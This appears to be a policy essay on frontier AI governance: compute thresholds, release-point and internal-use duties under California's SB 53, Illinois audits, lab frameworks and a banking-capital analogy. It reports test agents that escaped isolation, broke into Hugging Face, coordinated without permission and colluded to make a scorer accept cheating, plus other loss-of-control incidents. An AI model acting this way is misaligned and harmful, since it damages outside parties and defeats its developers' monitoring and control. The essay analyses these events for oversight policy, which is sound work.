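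Hybrid laws might still make it easier to replace the model-level trigger later, because companies and officials are getting used to a test based on the developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a law that combines the two approaches could be a sensible step toward a fuller entity-based trigger. But each added test removes a reason to replace the old one. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports the investor David Sacks's complaint, made in October 2026, that a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25 would eventually cover startups. Adding a revenue test could satisfy that complaint while leaving the model-level trigger in place.

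California could cover models like o1-mini without replacing the trigger. SB 53's employee protections already apply to dangers from any of a frontier developer's foundation models, whatever their size. If the rest of the law used the same wording, it would still apply only to companies with a model above 10^26, but their frameworks and release reports would have to address their smaller models too. Those companies might resist, since the change would restore much of what lawmakers took out in 2025.

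## Duties tied to a model's release

The compute threshold determines which models a law covers. A separate part of the framework determines when the developer must act, and the most important date is often the day of release. SB 53's transparency report, for example, is a release-point duty because it is due then. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke into another company's systems. OpenAI had no plans to release the model, so its transparency report would never have come due.

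### Why the first frameworks waited for release

Misuse by strangers was a major concern in early frameworks. Strangers can't misuse a model before its public release unless they steal it, so it made sense to check the model just before release. Release also has a definite date, so outsiders can see whether a promised report came out on time. A company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, so it needs to check the model beforehand.

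Waiting until a model's release to apply safety duties added little risk while models were weak. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) explained that the limitations of the company's models had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. A model too weak to do severe harm when millions of people used it was also unlikely to do severe harm in a laboratory.

The first frameworks put some checks before release. Anthropic's 2023 policy scheduled tests by elapsed time and growth in effective compute, whether or not a release was coming. Most of the policies that METR compared also include conditions for halting development. But a company could set a much higher bar for halting development than for blocking a release. The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, ruled out releasing a model still graded "high" after safeguards were added, but ruled out further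 development only for a model graded "critical".

A check just before release comes too late for some risks:

- **Theft.** A model's weights exist as files long before launch, and a thief can copy them at any time.
- **Misuse by insiders.** Employees may have internal tools with fewer restrictions than the public product. For the most capable models, Anthropic recommends controls on every insider, including the chief executive.
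- **Harmful acts by the model itself.** A model can do damage while its developer is still testing it or using it for the company's own work.

AI systems used inside a company can also undermine its release check. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy describes systems inside major AI companies that could manipulate how their successors are trained, or the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. If that happened, a company could run every test it had promised before a release and still misjudge whether the model is safe.

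Safeguards are also often weakest inside the company. Testers remove a model's refusals to find out what it can do, and a model in training may not have learned to refuse yet. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) quotes researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning as saying that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" in many cases.

### High before release, Critical during development

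OpenAI's 2025 framework kept the two thresholds from 2023. It requires safeguards before release for High models and during development for Critical ones. High models also need stronger security during development to guard against theft.

For cyberattack abilities, OpenAI added a check between those two points. A model rated High in that category needs safeguards against misalignment (the model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) before large-scale internal deployment. The company reasoned that a model able to get past its sandbox or its monitors "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks." OpenAI had described this danger by April 2025, more than a year before something close to it happened in the Hugging Face incident.

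The rule still left a gap during testing. A company tests a model to learn whether it is Critical, and a sufficiently capable model could do harm during those tests. The stricter rule doesn't apply until the results come in, unless the company assumes beforehand that the model is Critical. The extra check for cyber abilities may not fill the gap either, because it applies to "deployment", which may not include running a model in a test.

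### Reports that follow the calendar

In February 2026, Anthropic further separated its reporting duties from model releases when version 3.0 of its policy introduced Risk Reports. The company promised to publish one every three to six months and said it would not publish one with each new model. Each report covers all of its public models and any internal models that Anthropic decides could pose significant risks beyond those of the public ones. These internal models must include any that it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

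Williams and Freund note that the contents of Risk Reports look broadly consistent with what SB 53 already called for in its quarterly reports. The main difference is who can read them.

| Document | What sets the date | Which unreleased models it covers | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 transparency report | Release of a new frontier model | None | The public |
| SB 53 internal-use summary | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Frontier models whose internal use the developer has assessed for catastrophic risk | The state |
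| Anthropic's Risk Report | Every three to six months | Those that Anthropic judges could add significant risk | The public, with redactions |
| Anthropic's interim discussion | Within 30 days of judging that an internal model belongs in a Risk Report | The same | The public |

California's summaries are confidential because of a compromise. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 lists the removal of internal-use assessments from the public disclosure rules among the changes to the bill. Legislators had therefore considered public reporting on internal models and chosen a weaker form, which suggests that the limit came from bargaining rather than from overlooking the problem.

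Reporting on a calendar also has a weakness, because a new model can arrive the day after a report. Suppose Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on 1 January, and its researchers start using a new model for large-scale autonomous work on 2 January. The next full report might not appear until July. The 30-day rule helps, because if Anthropic decides at once that the model belongs in a report, it must publish a discussion by 1 February. But if it takes six weeks to decide, the deadline moves to mid-March.

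Either way, the researchers are already using the model. Anthropic also promised to revisit its decisions to deploy such models internally and discuss whether they still seem reasonable. That should discourage careless decisions, and Williams and Freund are right to welcome the openness. But a report written after the company has taken a risk is different from a check required beforehand.

### An incident before any release

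OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* briefly describes what happened in July when the company tested its models' cyberattack abilities with reduced safeguards to see the full extent of the risk. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to attack.

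Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safeguards. KQED, a public broadcaster, reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests.

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI and described their findings in August (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reports that about 1,200 agents communicated without permission between 7 and 13 July. The agents also worked together for days on ways to make the test's scoring system accept cheating.

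The harm was limited. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets and its other customer-facing services were unaffected.

The table goes through the duties that might have applied. It assumes that the research model passed SB 53's compute threshold.

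| Duty | Did it apply in July? |
|---|---|
| SB 53: publish a report at release | No, because there was no release |
| SB 53: write a framework and follow it | Yes, though OpenAI decides most of what its framework promises |
| SB 53: send the state summaries of internal-use assessments | Yes, for any assessments that OpenAI had made |
| SB 53: report a critical safety incident | Arguable |
| OpenAI's policy: safeguards for High models before release | No |
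| OpenAI's policy: safeguards for High cyber models before large-scale internal deployment | Unclear, if the model was High, because this was a test |
| OpenAI's policy: halt development of Critical models | No, because OpenAI had not designated any model as Critical |

(The last answer follows from OpenAI's statement in September that Astra was the first model it had put at that level.)

SB 53 also covers a developer's internal use of its models. A framework must address the risks of that use, including a model getting around oversight, and the developer must explain how it reviews its safeguards before it uses a model "extensively internally". But a developer can satisfy these requirements with cautious wording. OpenAI's legal framework states that its risk assessment process "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle", which would be hard to violate because "may" doesn't require an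 assessment at any particular point.

### Whether anyone had to report it

The duty to report an incident is the hardest to settle. SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require death or bodily injury following either interference with a model's weights or a loss of control. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The July intrusion fits none of these three, since nobody reported an injury and the damage involving five datasets was far below $1 billion.

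The remaining kind does not require an injury. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes it as a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The agents' efforts to mislead the scoring system plausibly fit this description. The statute excludes evaluations designed to bring out that behavior, but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, not whether the agents would deceive OpenAI.

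The remaining question is whether the break-in showed that a catastrophe had become more likely. It seems reasonable to think so, because agents that can break into one company unprompted might break into a hospital or a power company. A lawyer for the developer could reply that the agents were trying to do well on a test and took very little. The statute doesn't define how much extra risk is material.

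It is also uncertain when the deadline fell. California allows 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI began a security response on 5 July to trouble in an internal service. If that counts as discovery, the 15 days ended on 20 July, the day before OpenAI announced the incident. If discovery means learning about the attack on Hugging Face, the deadline was later.

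Outsiders may not find out whether OpenAI filed a report, because the state's portal accepts these reports confidentially (Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). State lawmakers told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that it was unclear whether AI companies were following state law at all.

Legislators had also narrowed this duty. According to the Assembly's analysis, the bill limited some categories of incident to those that result in harm. An earlier version might have covered the loss of control in July without any argument about deception.

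### The lawsuit and the road not taken

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models but deliberately leaves them out when it trains and experiments with models. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

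The caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, neither of which depends on whether a company has released anything. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful practices in general, so the state could also use it to argue that OpenAI broke SB 53. Xinhua gives the penalty as $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so it would take 400 violations to match SB 53's maximum penalty for one. But the state also wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it works, which could matter far more than the fines.

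In Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. This reply has some merit, since Axios reports that Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure, found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during evaluations. But it answers the charge that OpenAI was unusually careless better than the charge that it had too few safeguards.

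California's vetoed SB 1047 would have imposed duties earlier, requiring developers to have a safety plan, cybersecurity protections and a way to shut a model down before they began training it. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that it would have covered the July incident. He seems right that the incident would have fallen within the bill's scope, but nobody can know whether OpenAI's plan would have anticipated what the agents did.

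OpenAI opposed that bill but has since called for SB 53 to be strengthened. According to the blogger Goryachev, OpenAI asked lawmakers in August to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development. One of the companies that resisted an earlier checkpoint now supports something like it, after an incident that outsiders could see.

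### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI had a monitoring system in July, but it wasn't running on the model that escaped. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. A company that bases its monitoring on a model's estimated abilities will monitor the model too lightly if the estimate is too low. OpenAI later made monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was about the same size as the research model.

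It also began to ask for evidence at more points. In August, OpenAI described changes to its monitoring, alignment and research security in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, which would put a checkpoint in the middle of training. OpenAI says it is still building towards full safety cases of the sort that aviation and nuclear power use.

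By November, OpenAI was describing its safeguards in terms of three stages. A model has to pass a safety review to move from one stage to the next, and the review covers both the model and the safeguards. 日本時事新聞 summarizes the stages as follows.

| Stage | Who uses the model | What OpenAI mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
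| Internal deployment | Employees, for their ordinary work | Alignment, classifiers that block dangerous activity, and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and other organizations | Alignment, classifiers, and investigation of suspicious accounts afterwards |

OpenAI relies on isolation in the research stage because it doesn't think alignment alone can prevent harm yet. A model in training hasn't finished its safety training, and it takes many actions that no person reviews. Researchers also sometimes run larger groups of agents than the public can. In one mathematics project, OpenAI had 10,000 agents working together.

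Internal deployment brings a different danger because the model can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code, so a mistake could affect the systems OpenAI uses to build its next model. Before deploying a model internally, OpenAI tests how it behaves and how easy it is to monitor. OpenAI also installs the classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for public releases.

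Release adds many more users, some of whom want to do harm. At this point OpenAI runs further tests, publishes the results and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers. It also reviews the warnings its monitors raised during internal use. The release check can therefore draw on months of real work as well as tests, which is a considerable improvement if the company takes those warnings seriously.

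On 20 September, during the research stage, an agent in training sent questions to a chatbot outside OpenAI, although the company had tried to cut its training environments off from the internet. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to look into it three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the run. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated. It has since built a central control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

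The isolation failed again, but this time OpenAI noticed before anyone outside told it. Two and a half hours is still a long time for an agent that works faster than a person. The 35-second limit addresses only part of that delay, because it starts when someone gives the instruction and doesn't cover the time a person takes to decide to give it.

Moving every check to an earlier stage would also have drawbacks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026), published the day before OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident, describes an internal model that could work by itself for very long periods. Employees saw it do things that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. Without the internal use, the company might have discovered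 the same failures only after release. Internal use creates some risks but also helps reveal them, so banning it until a model had passed every test would remove some of the evidence needed to build those tests.

### Washington still checks before release

The federal government, meanwhile, still ties its new checks to a model's release. In 2026 it set up a voluntary arrangement for access to frontier models before deployment, alongside testing agreements between developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within NIST. The approach dates to August 2024, when CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. The Senate draft would let the government block a model's release.

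The period just before release is a good time for a government to test a model. The model is nearly finished, so the tests cover something close to what the public will get. Officials may also know things about weapons that companies don't. And the developer wants to launch, so it has a reason to answer questions quickly.

But a pre-launch check is never required for a model that a company never intends to release. The research model behind most of the July attack was not intended for release. Some developers may volunteer such models for testing, but a company that underestimates a model, as OpenAI did, is unlikely to think of offering it.

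OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes both approaches. It calls for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment, and cites the July incident in arguing for better alignment, monitoring and security across the industry.

### Replacing release or adding to it

So far, companies and governments have added new checkpoints while keeping the one at release. Anthropic has come closest to replacing it, because it publishes Risk Reports on a regular schedule. But it also publishes a discussion when it releases a model significantly more capable than those in its latest report. OpenAI's three stages end with release, when the heaviest testing for misuse by the public takes place. SB 53 required a report at release and included duties about internal use from the start.

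The survival of the release check is weak evidence of lock-in, because nobody in this debate seems to want to remove it. People outside the company still get access to a model on the day of release, so a company or legislature designing a framework from scratch would probably include a check at that point.

It matters more whether the new checkpoints can become as firm as the old one. OpenAI rearranged its research controls within weeks of the incident, which suggests that companies are not stuck with the 2023 design. But these changes are voluntary, and OpenAI's November account mostly describes current practice. Only a new law, or perhaps a rule from New York's new office, could make an earlier checkpoint binding.

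An earlier checkpoint is also harder to define, because release is one event, while internal use grows gradually from a few researchers to the whole company. A law could attach duties to the start of training, as SB 1047 would have done, but a developer knows least about a model at that point. It could require documentation before a reinforcement learning run continues, though someone would have to define a separate run. It might also require a public report once a developer uses a model "extensively internally", a phrase from SB 53, if the legislature defined "extensively". Drafting these rules looks manageable, but passing them may be harder, since California's legislators have already turned a public duty about internal models into a confidential one.

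Earlier checkpoints also depend more on the developer's honesty. Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but usually not when it starts using one internally. The July incident became public after another company noticed that the agents had attacked it. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and had told the public about 27.

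## Developers assessing themselves

In 2024 Anthropic checked how well it had followed its own safety policy and found several lapses, including the late tests and the missing safety margin. Some of its tests had also left out basic ways of drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. Anthropic concluded that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it made the next version of the policy more flexible. It may well have been right about the risk, but Anthropic had written the rules, run the tests, judged the results and checked its own compliance, and outsiders knew only what it chose to tell them.

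This kind of self-assessment is part of a framework's architecture. It is easy to misdescribe because a law can give one of the jobs involved to an outsider and leave the rest to the developer.

### Four roles that one company can hold

Suppose a company fears that its next model could help someone make a biological weapon. Somebody then has to do four jobs:

- **Write the standard:** decide how much help is too much, and which safeguards that level calls for.
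- **Run the tests:** measure what the model can do.
- **Judge the results:** decide whether the model has crossed the line and whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
- **Check compliance:** find out whether the company did what it had promised.

Bringing in outsiders for one part of an assessment does little to make the other parts independent. A company could hire the best biology laboratory in the country to run its tests and still decide for itself which scores are worrying.

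| Instrument | Writes the standard | Runs the tests | Judges the results | Checks compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic | Anthropic, with outside help where it sees fit | Its chief executive and the official in charge of the policy | Anthropic, plus a yearly outside review of procedure |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, on ten required topics | The developer | The developer | The attorney general, without an auditor |
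| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer, on the same ten topics | The developer | The developer | An outside auditor every year, and the attorney general |
| The EU Code | The Code sets the method, and the developer sets the level of acceptable risk | The developer and, with two exceptions, outside evaluators | The developer, subject to the AI Office | The AI Office |

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy gives two people the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If their case relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. The yearly outside review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the right people signed a Risk Report without assessing whether their approval was justified.

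In California, a framework must cover the developer's use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards, according to Mayer Brown (2025). CSIS reads the final law as letting developers choose whether to use third parties, as long as they disclose what they did.

The EU has gone furthest in bringing outsiders into testing. The AI Act allows internal evaluations, but the Code calls for external ones unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer can't find suitable experts. Companies objected that this went beyond the Act, while Yoshua Bengio insisted that they should not "grade their own homework." The Act also lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if it suspects a systemic risk. SB 53 gives no California official a similar power.

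### How audits entered and left the bills

American legislators have mostly tried to give the job of checking compliance to auditors. California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024, would have placed duties on auditors. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, introduced in February 2025, would have made developers hire an auditor at least once a year to report on whether they had followed their own safety protocols.

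SB 53 did not require audits at first. In June 2025, a report that Governor Newsom had commissioned after vetoing SB 1047 recommended third-party assessments, and in July an Assembly committee added yearly audits to the bill. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the requirement would not have started until 2030, to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reports that the committee approved the bill by nine votes to none. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, explained that developers "will be defining their own safety protocols" and would then have to follow them. So even when SB 53 included audits, it let the companies write the standard.

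Legislators removed the audits before the final vote, and a later California State Assembly analysis lists the removal first among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. New York's RAISE Act initially required third-party evaluation, but CSIS reports that fierce opposition led legislators to remove the requirement.

Illinois kept its audit requirement and became the first state to impose one on large frontier developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The Daily Herald reports that lawmakers amended the clause to clarify the auditors' qualifications, the content of the audit and the protection of confidential information, after Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency agency and a group called Secure AI raised concerns. Lawmakers also moved the starting date from 2027 to 2028.

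Between the May amendment and the enacted law, the Illinois General Assembly loosened the audit rules in one respect and tightened them in another. The May text would have let state officials see the auditor's report with redactions only where federal law required them. The enacted text also lets a developer remove trade secrets and material that could affect cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The May text would also have let a developer rely on a federal incident-reporting rule that involved no audits, but legislators later closed that gap.

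Michigan's pending bill would require audits, but CSIS warns that legislators might drop the requirement, as California's did. Virginia has told officials to study whether a system of independent verification organizations would work, according to DLA Piper (2026).

Legislators in California and New York wanted audits but gave them up to win over opponents, which looks like ordinary bargaining. In Illinois, the audit clause passed with industry support. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) note in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that both Anthropic and OpenAI backed the law. One possible reason is that the audit requires less of them than its name suggests.

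### What an Illinois auditor will check

From 1 January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. A company that grows large enough later has 90 days to comply. The duty to publish a framework starts on the same date, so the first auditors may have only a short record to examine.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. It can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict note-taking.

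The audit concerns "compliance with the requirements of this Section", which covers frameworks, release reports and internal-use summaries. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

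A company's framework might promise to give each new model a 50-question biology test and to add safeguards if the model answers at least 45 questions correctly. An auditor can check whether the company gave the test, scored it honestly and added the safeguards when a model scored 46. But the duty to audit compliance doesn't cover whether the questions were too easy or whether the safeguards should have started at 30. If the company raises the threshold to 48 the next year and publishes a justification, the next auditor will use 48.

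The law does leave one way to question the standard itself. The same section forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor could object if a company called a model safe based on an absurdly easy test. But reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt, so the rule would probably catch only extreme cases.

A compliance audit is still worth having. Other companies might be less willing than Anthropic to publish lapses like those it found in 2024, and an audit could uncover them. A company that skips the audit faces the same penalties as one that breaks its own framework. But Illinois has given outsiders only one of the four roles, and a developer that passes every audit could still have a bad framework.

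### Why developers keep the other roles

The simplest reason is that developers know the most about their models. They can see the training data, run experiments that nobody else can afford and hire many of the people who know how to interpret the results. Outsiders need developers' help to write standards and usually depend on developers' evidence to judge the results. This advantage grows with practice, which is one way Pierson expects an arrangement to become harder to replace.

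Auditors are also scarce. Malackowski and Malackowski complain that Illinois has described a profession that doesn't exist. Anthropic similarly says in its policy that there are no well-established organizations or procedures for outside review of its Risk Reports.

Laws that don't require developers to hire auditors help keep auditors scarce. Suppose an audit firm needs $20 million a year for specialists and secure offices. Five large developers could split that at $4 million each, but a developer that hired the firm alone would have to pay the full amount. Developers that would gladly pay $4 million for a credible audit might therefore all keep assessing themselves, and legislators could cite the lack of auditors as a reason not to require audits. This would be lock-in, because the cost of being the first to switch would keep in place an arrangement that everyone might prefer to replace.

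Illinois has begun to address this problem by guaranteeing some demand for evaluators, with about eighteen months' notice. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could also help by voluntarily committing to work with review organizations, which would give people a reason to set them up. The EU Code is less helpful. Its exception for developers that can't find suitable experts is reasonable for any one company, but it removes the demand for evaluators where they are missing.

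An auditor would find it hard to stay independent with so few customers. Using public estimates from May 2026, CSIS identified only two developers whose models had clearly passed the American compute threshold, though others have probably passed it since. Anthropic doesn't want reviewers "whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies". That would rule out a specialist firm that audited only frontier developers. A large accounting firm would easily qualify, but it would have to hire the technical experts, which the Illinois law allows.

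Finally, many companies want to keep their discretion, and they opposed outside assessment in California, New York and Brussels. Their opposition is an obstacle to change but not lock-in, because they like the present rule. The right remedy depends on whether the main problem is this opposition or a shortage of auditors. A law with a distant starting date should solve a shortage, but it would give companies that don't want auditors several years to get it repealed.

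### Anthropic's experiment with outside reviewers

Anthropic has begun to let outsiders comment on its judgment, which is more than Illinois requires. Version 3.0 of its policy guaranteed an external review of a Risk Report only if the report met two conditions:

1. It covered a "highly capable" model, meaning one that had crossed the AI research threshold.
2. Anthropic had redacted it so heavily that a reader of the public version couldn't judge whether its conclusions were right.

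The chief executive, the official in charge of the policy, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust made the decision about redactions. Requiring both conditions makes some sense, since outside experts can assess a nearly complete report without a special arrangement. But the company's leaders controlled most of the process. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic would set its own goals, judge its own progress and decide what to redact.

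When a review does take place, its terms are fairly strong. The reviewer receives the report with almost nothing removed, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days covering the quality of the reasoning, any disagreement with the main claims and whether the redactions were justified. The reviewer must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish criticism, including of how Anthropic handled the review.

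Nine weeks after releasing version 3.0, Anthropic released version 3.2, which lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review of all or part of any Risk Report, even one that doesn't meet the two conditions. The Trust must also approve the choice of reviewers, whereas previously Anthropic only had to consult it. This is a real change in who can start a review, but the Trust is part of Anthropic's own governance and the reviews it requests may be private.

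Anthropic narrowed another check in July. Its policy relies partly on employees to object if the public version of a report leaves out too much. All staff with regular clearance used to receive the unredacted version, but version 3.4 of the policy guarantees it only to a group of at least 200, while the rest see a lightly redacted one. The company said some information was too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew. Version 3.4 also requires Anthropic to disclose publicly that it has made redactions.

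Outside reviews should now become more common, because Anthropic met that threshold in November and the policy's list of responses includes outside review of Risk Reports. The list doesn't mention redactions. METR's estimate of how much AI had sped up research, which was based on private figures, is an example of what a reviewer can add. But METR was measuring against a threshold that Anthropic had written and remained free to rewrite.

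Anthropic made these changes through the same quick process it uses for thresholds, so self-assessment has been easy to adjust as a feature of company policy. But the adjustments have all concerned who can see and comment on Anthropic's judgments, and none has given an outsider the power to overrule them.

### Whether government should write the standard

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) thinks outside comment is not enough. Its *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that companies that might benefit from weak oversight shouldn't write the rules that bind them. It accuses all three leading developers of abandoning or sidestepping safety promises over the past two years, and notes that no outside standard prevented this. Anthropic's abandoned pause commitment fits this description. An Illinois audit would not have prevented Anthropic from abandoning it, because an auditor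 has to accept whatever framework is in force.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that a federal regulator set minimum standards, drawing on developers' expertise without letting them write the final text. It separates checking whether a developer follows its framework ("compliance assurance") from checking whether the framework is good enough ("adequacy assurance"). Private firms could eventually take over much of the compliance assurance, but the government would never delegate adequacy assurance.

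ARI agrees that there is no healthy market of private verifiers yet, and concludes that government examiners should do all the checking at first. Some would test models, and others would study each company's safety practices, as the Federal Reserve's permanent teams do at the largest banks. Private verifiers would then join, one area of risk at a time, once the regulator had certified that enough of them were qualified. In the final phase, a developer would choose one verifier for each area and the government would assign another, which would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient one.

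This plan would also create some lock-in on purpose. The regulator could add areas of risk but not remove them, and could never accept a lower margin of safety than in the previous cycle. ARI wants to stop companies from backsliding, but a regulator that set a standard too high by mistake would struggle to lower it. The plan partly addresses this problem, because technical requirements could relax if safety research showed that the public would be no less safe, and the whole system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

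The argument for waiting to require outside audits is that nobody knows how to do them well yet. Anthropic calls its external reviews an experiment. It gave up some of its fixed testing methods because new research could make them out of date. A government standard would take longer to correct than a company policy. A poor audit might also do harm if the public took a pass as proof that a model was safe. And each outside auditor has to see secrets that a thief or a foreign government would want.

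These are good reasons to be careful about letting outsiders judge whether a framework is adequate. They are weaker reasons to keep auditors from checking whether a company ran the tests it promised, because that requires much less agreement about the science. Inexperience is also a better argument for delaying the duty than for abandoning it, and California had already allowed a delay of more than four years when it dropped the clause.

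The government examiners in ARI's proposal would need the same scarce skills as private auditors, and ARI admits that they would need dedicated funding and special hiring powers. The proposal's strongest point is that a government can learn from developers' expertise without letting them decide how much risk the public should accept.

### How bank regulators limited self-assessment

Bank regulators have had a similar dispute. A bank must fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, so that it can absorb losses. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets the international standards for how much capital banks need. Its first accord, in 1988, sorted loans into a few fixed categories, so a loan to a financially strong company usually required as much capital as a loan to a weak one.

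Basel II, agreed in 2004, let banks estimate some of their own risks. With a supervisor's approval, a bank could use its own model to predict how likely a borrower was to default, then put the result into a formula written by the Basel Committee. This made the rules more sensitive to differences in risk. It also gave banks a reason to be optimistic, because a lower estimate of risk meant they needed less capital, which is expensive.

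In 2013 the committee reported the results of asking banks to assess the same hypothetical loans. The banks' models differed enough to move some of their capital ratios by as much as two percentage points in either direction from a 10 percent benchmark. Some of that variation could reflect honest disagreement, but outsiders could no longer be sure that two banks with the same ratio were equally safe.

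The committee responded in 2017, in the final part of Basel III, with an "output floor". A bank may still use its own models, but its total risk-weighted assets (its loans and other assets, adjusted for risk) can't be less than 72.5 percent of the figure from the standard method.

Suppose the bank's risk-weighted assets are $100 billion under the standard method and $55 billion under its own models. At a basic capital requirement of 8 percent, the bank would have needed $4.4 billion in capital using its own figure. The floor raises its risk-weighted assets to $72.5 billion and the requirement to $5.8 billion. If its models had given $80 billion, the floor would have made no difference, and the bank would have needed $6.4 billion.

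Regulators also stopped banks from using their own models for a few purposes, such as estimating losses from fraud and system failures. They let banks keep using them for much ordinary lending. Banks had spent years building the models, and supervisors still thought they contained useful information. The committee agreed on the floor thirteen years after Basel II, and its timetable doesn't bring the floor fully into force until 2028. Self-assessment in banking was slow to change, but regulators could limit it without abolishing it.

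A similar floor for AI might be a common set of tests whose results determine the minimum safeguards. A developer could use its own tests to justify being more careful than the floor required, but not less. Banks have long records of which borrowers failed to repay, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, so a common test could be badly wrong. Companies might also train their models to do well on it.

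Developers under SB 53 also have more freedom than banks had even under Basel II, when the Basel Committee wrote the formula and supervisors had to approve each model. When those regulators added a floor, they could base it on an existing standard method, but California would have to write one before it could add a floor of its own.

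## How the problem is framed and named

Bank regulators could argue about how to measure losses because they already agreed on what a loss was. AI developers had no comparable agreement in 2023. A company had to decide which harms belonged in a safety framework and what might cause them before it could write a threshold or choose a test. Hall's account of British economic policy suggests that this layer should change last, if at all, but companies have revised it several times.

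### Disasters that a model causes directly

Anthropic's 2023 policy covered large-scale devastation "directly caused by an AI model" that would not have happened otherwise. In a footnote, Anthropic excluded broader social processes in which AI plays an indirect part, though it called them important too. The company was concerned that someone could deliberately use a model to do enormous harm, for instance with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, or that a model could act against its designers' wishes and spread without anyone intending it.

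The White House's October 2023 executive order contained a very similar list. Its examples were models that could help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automate serious hacking, or escape human control through deception.

In both documents, the danger lies in what a model can do. ARC Evals, the research group that later became METR, defined a responsible scaling policy by the level of AI capabilities that a developer can handle safely with its current protections. Testing the model is the obvious response to a danger defined this way, and OpenAI made "tracking catastrophic risk level via evaluations" the first element of its 2023 framework. Someone who thought the danger lay mainly in how hospitals or armies use AI would have started by inspecting those institutions.

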